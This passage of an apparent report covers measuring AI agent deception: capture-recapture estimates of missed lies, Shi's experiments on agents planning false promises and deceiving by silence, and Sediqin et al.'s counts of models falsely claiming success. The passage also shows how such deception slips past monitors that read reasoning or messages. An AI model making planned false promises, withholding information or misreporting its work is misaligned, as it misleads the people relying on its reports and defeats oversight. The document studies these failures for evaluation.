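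With counts this small, the estimate of 60 has a standard error of about 5, so the checks could have missed anywhere from almost none to about 20 lies. The evaluator should confirm that the flagged statements are lies before calculating the estimate. If 10 of the first check's 40 flags were false alarms that the other check didn't share, removing them would lower the estimate to 30 × 30/20 = 45.

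#### When the checks share a blind spot

Suppose neither check can detect another 40 lies, perhaps because both rely on the inspection log and the reporter falsified it. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 60. But there are now 100 lies, and the checks missed 50 instead of ten.

The first check caught 40 of the 100 lies and the second caught 30. If the checks were independent, about 12 lies would have been caught by both, but 20 were, because the checks tend to succeed and fail on the same lies. This larger overlap makes the estimator overestimate the share of lies each check catches, so its estimate of the total is too low.

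A second check is also less useful when it shares the first one's blind spots. *Context Engineering* calculates that if two independent checks each catch 55 percent of defects, together they catch about 80 percent. If both always catch the same defects, the second adds nothing. Two checks that run on the same language model may come closer to this case.

The estimate will instead be too high if one check mainly catches false logs and the other mainly catches false prices, because few lies will trigger both. The evaluator can look for either error by planting several kinds of lie and counting how often both checks catch each kind.

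### What checks miss in language-model agents

In *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Shi (2026) studied deception by language-model agents in three settings. The experimenter has different evidence in each setting, and in each one a monitoring method that seems reasonable fails.

#### Promises in a single round

Nine models played six simple games in groups of three to five. The experimenter assigned every player a public announcement, such as how many fish it would catch from a shared lake. The model saw all the announcements and then chose its action privately. It broke its announced promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios on average.

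On average, models broke the promise 73 percent of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, and 38 percent of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense. A single rate of broken promises therefore leaves out differences that matter to a receiver.

Shi also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning behind most broken promises either never mentioned the announcement or didn't acknowledge departing from it. A monitor that looks for deceptive reasoning would miss these cases. But the models hadn't chosen the announcements, so this is weak evidence about how they treat their own promises, and the broken promises aren't necessarily lies.

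#### Planned false promises

In the second setting, five agents played the same games for ten rounds and wrote their own announcements. Each agent wrote a private plan before each announcement. The experiment used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and covered 126 combinations of game and group, each with 20 trials.

The rate of broken promises depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke one in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama broke 98 percent of its promises to order a cheap or an expensive meal, and GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent. In more than 99 percent of these cases, the agent's written private plan already differed from its announcement, so the agents appear to have planned most of their false promises.

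The rates of broken promises also changed over time. In the dining game, Claude broke all its promises in the first round and only 6 percent in the next. In a game where someone has to volunteer for a costly task, GPT-5.2 broke 10 percent in the first round and over 30 percent by the fifth. A one-round test could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how often a model breaks its promises.

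After every round, the agents rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. When one Llama agent dined with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 per round on average while they earned 2.62. Yet its trust in them rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 3.3 in the later ones. Shi attributes the rise to Claude's announcements, which became more accurate as it began to admit that it would order the expensive meal. The trust ratings reflected this accuracy, so they didn't show that Llama was earning far less.

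#### Deception by silence

In the third setting, four GPT-5.4 agents gathered food and water for a settlement over ten rounds. Each saw only its own region and could send messages or stay silent. The prompts didn't mention honesty or deception. Shi ran 50 trials for each of three mixes of goals and compared each agent's messages with what it had seen and with its private plan.

| Agents' goals | Messages classed as deceptive | Agent-rounds with planned deception | Planned cases with no deceptive message |
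|---|---|---|---|
| All want the settlement to survive | 28.7% | 4.8% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 10.2% | 85.2% |
| All want the most resources | 21.7% | 24.7% | 92.9% |

Competing agents mostly deceived by withholding information. They planned deception in about a quarter of agent-rounds, but in 93 percent of those they sent no messages or only truthful ones, so a check on messages would find nothing to flag.

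Agents with a shared goal had the opposite pattern. In 20 percent of agent-rounds, they sent deceptive messages without having planned to. This was over four times as often as they planned deception, so someone who read only their plans would miss most of the deception.

The message figures probably overstate lying, because Shi's classifier counts any claim about a region the agent never visited as made up, even if the agent was passing on true information from another agent. Agents with a shared goal sent about twice as many messages as competing ones and may have relayed more of what they heard, which could explain part of their higher rate. The experiment also used only one model, at a low reasoning setting.

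Shi recommends checking agents' actions against their promises, and their messages against both their observations and their plans. This worked in the experiments because the experimenter had a complete log of what each agent saw. Our buyer has no such log, but it could still require a report on every item, so that an agent with bad news has to either disclose it or tell a lie that a later inspection might expose. The dining game suggests that some agents would then plan false reports instead, but the buyer can at least check those.

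### Claims of success compared with regraded results

Sediqin and colleagues had better evidence because their agents' work came with a way to grade it. They took 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and ran five models on each. For every run, they did the following:

1. They ran the benchmark's own grading program again on the saved output.
2. They used fixed text patterns to decide whether the agent's last message claimed success.
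3. If it did and the regraded result was a failure, they recorded a false claim.

Checking against a regraded result keeps a grading error from looking like a false claim. It also avoids relying on a language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Sediqin and colleagues cite earlier work in which confident wording swayed such judges, and they scored no more than 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

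The grading program couldn't be run again for 11 tasks, which left 97. Sediqin and colleagues later tested three newer models, the last three in the table. A "concrete defect" is a problem such as a missing file or a wrong value in work that the agent had reported as verified.

| Model | Confirmed false claims in 97 tasks | With a concrete defect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 |
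| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 4 |

A model that fails more often has more chances to claim success falsely, but this explains little of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, because they fell short of a full pass on similar numbers of tasks (82 and 73).

Sediqin and colleagues point out that their method shows only that a claim was false, not that the agent knew it was false. A receiver who acts on the claim suffers the same loss either way, but a penalty meant to deter lying may do little to prevent honest mistakes.

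The official results weren't always right either. For Muse Spark 1.2, 9 of the 22 recorded passes failed when the grading program ran again. A reputation score based on recorded passes would have counted those nine as good outcomes.

Results also varied between runs. When Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 87 tasks five times, its results varied among pass, partial credit and failure on 25 percent of the tasks. In another set of tests, which used 50 of the same tasks, its results varied on 46 percent. An evaluator should therefore repeat its own tests before relying on a measured rate.

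Across the first five models, only 19 of 84 recorded passes survived all of the paper's checks, which also covered made-up answers and unstable results. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes survived, and unstable results were the main reason the others failed. Both benchmarks have programs that grade the finished work. In a market where nobody can grade the work, the evaluator would have to rely on audits and planted lies.

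### Signs that a guarantee has lapsed

When the checks flag fewer reports, agents may be lying less or the checks may be missing more lies. Suppose flags drop from 6 per 100 reports to 3. If the checks still catch 60 percent of planted lies, the share of reports that are lies has probably halved, from about 10 percent to 5 percent. If they now catch only 30 percent, that share is still about 10 percent. The evaluator should keep planting lies after launch and update the planted lies as agents find new ways to lie.

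Some changes should send the buyer back to small purchases until it has tested the guarantee again:

- Outcomes stop arriving. In an earlier example, the threat of expulsion deterred lying only if checks caught at least 10.5 percent of lies. If the checks need to know how a purchase turned out, and catch half the lies when they do, outcomes must arrive for at least 21 percent of purchases.
- Deals become larger than those in the tests. A clean audit of deals worth up to 10 gives no limit on lying in deals worth 100, where a reporter has more to gain.
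- New agents arrive, or existing accounts switch to new models. Sonnet 4.6 made 55 confirmed false claims and Sonnet 5.5 made four on the same tasks, so a rate measured for one version may be badly wrong for the next. The change could as easily go in the other direction.
- Reporters or checks start making the same mistakes. Suppose the two checks still flag 40 and 30 lies, but the overlap rises from 20 to 28. The estimated total falls from 60 to 43, which suggests that the checks missed only one lie. They may have improved, or they may now run on the same model and miss the same lies.
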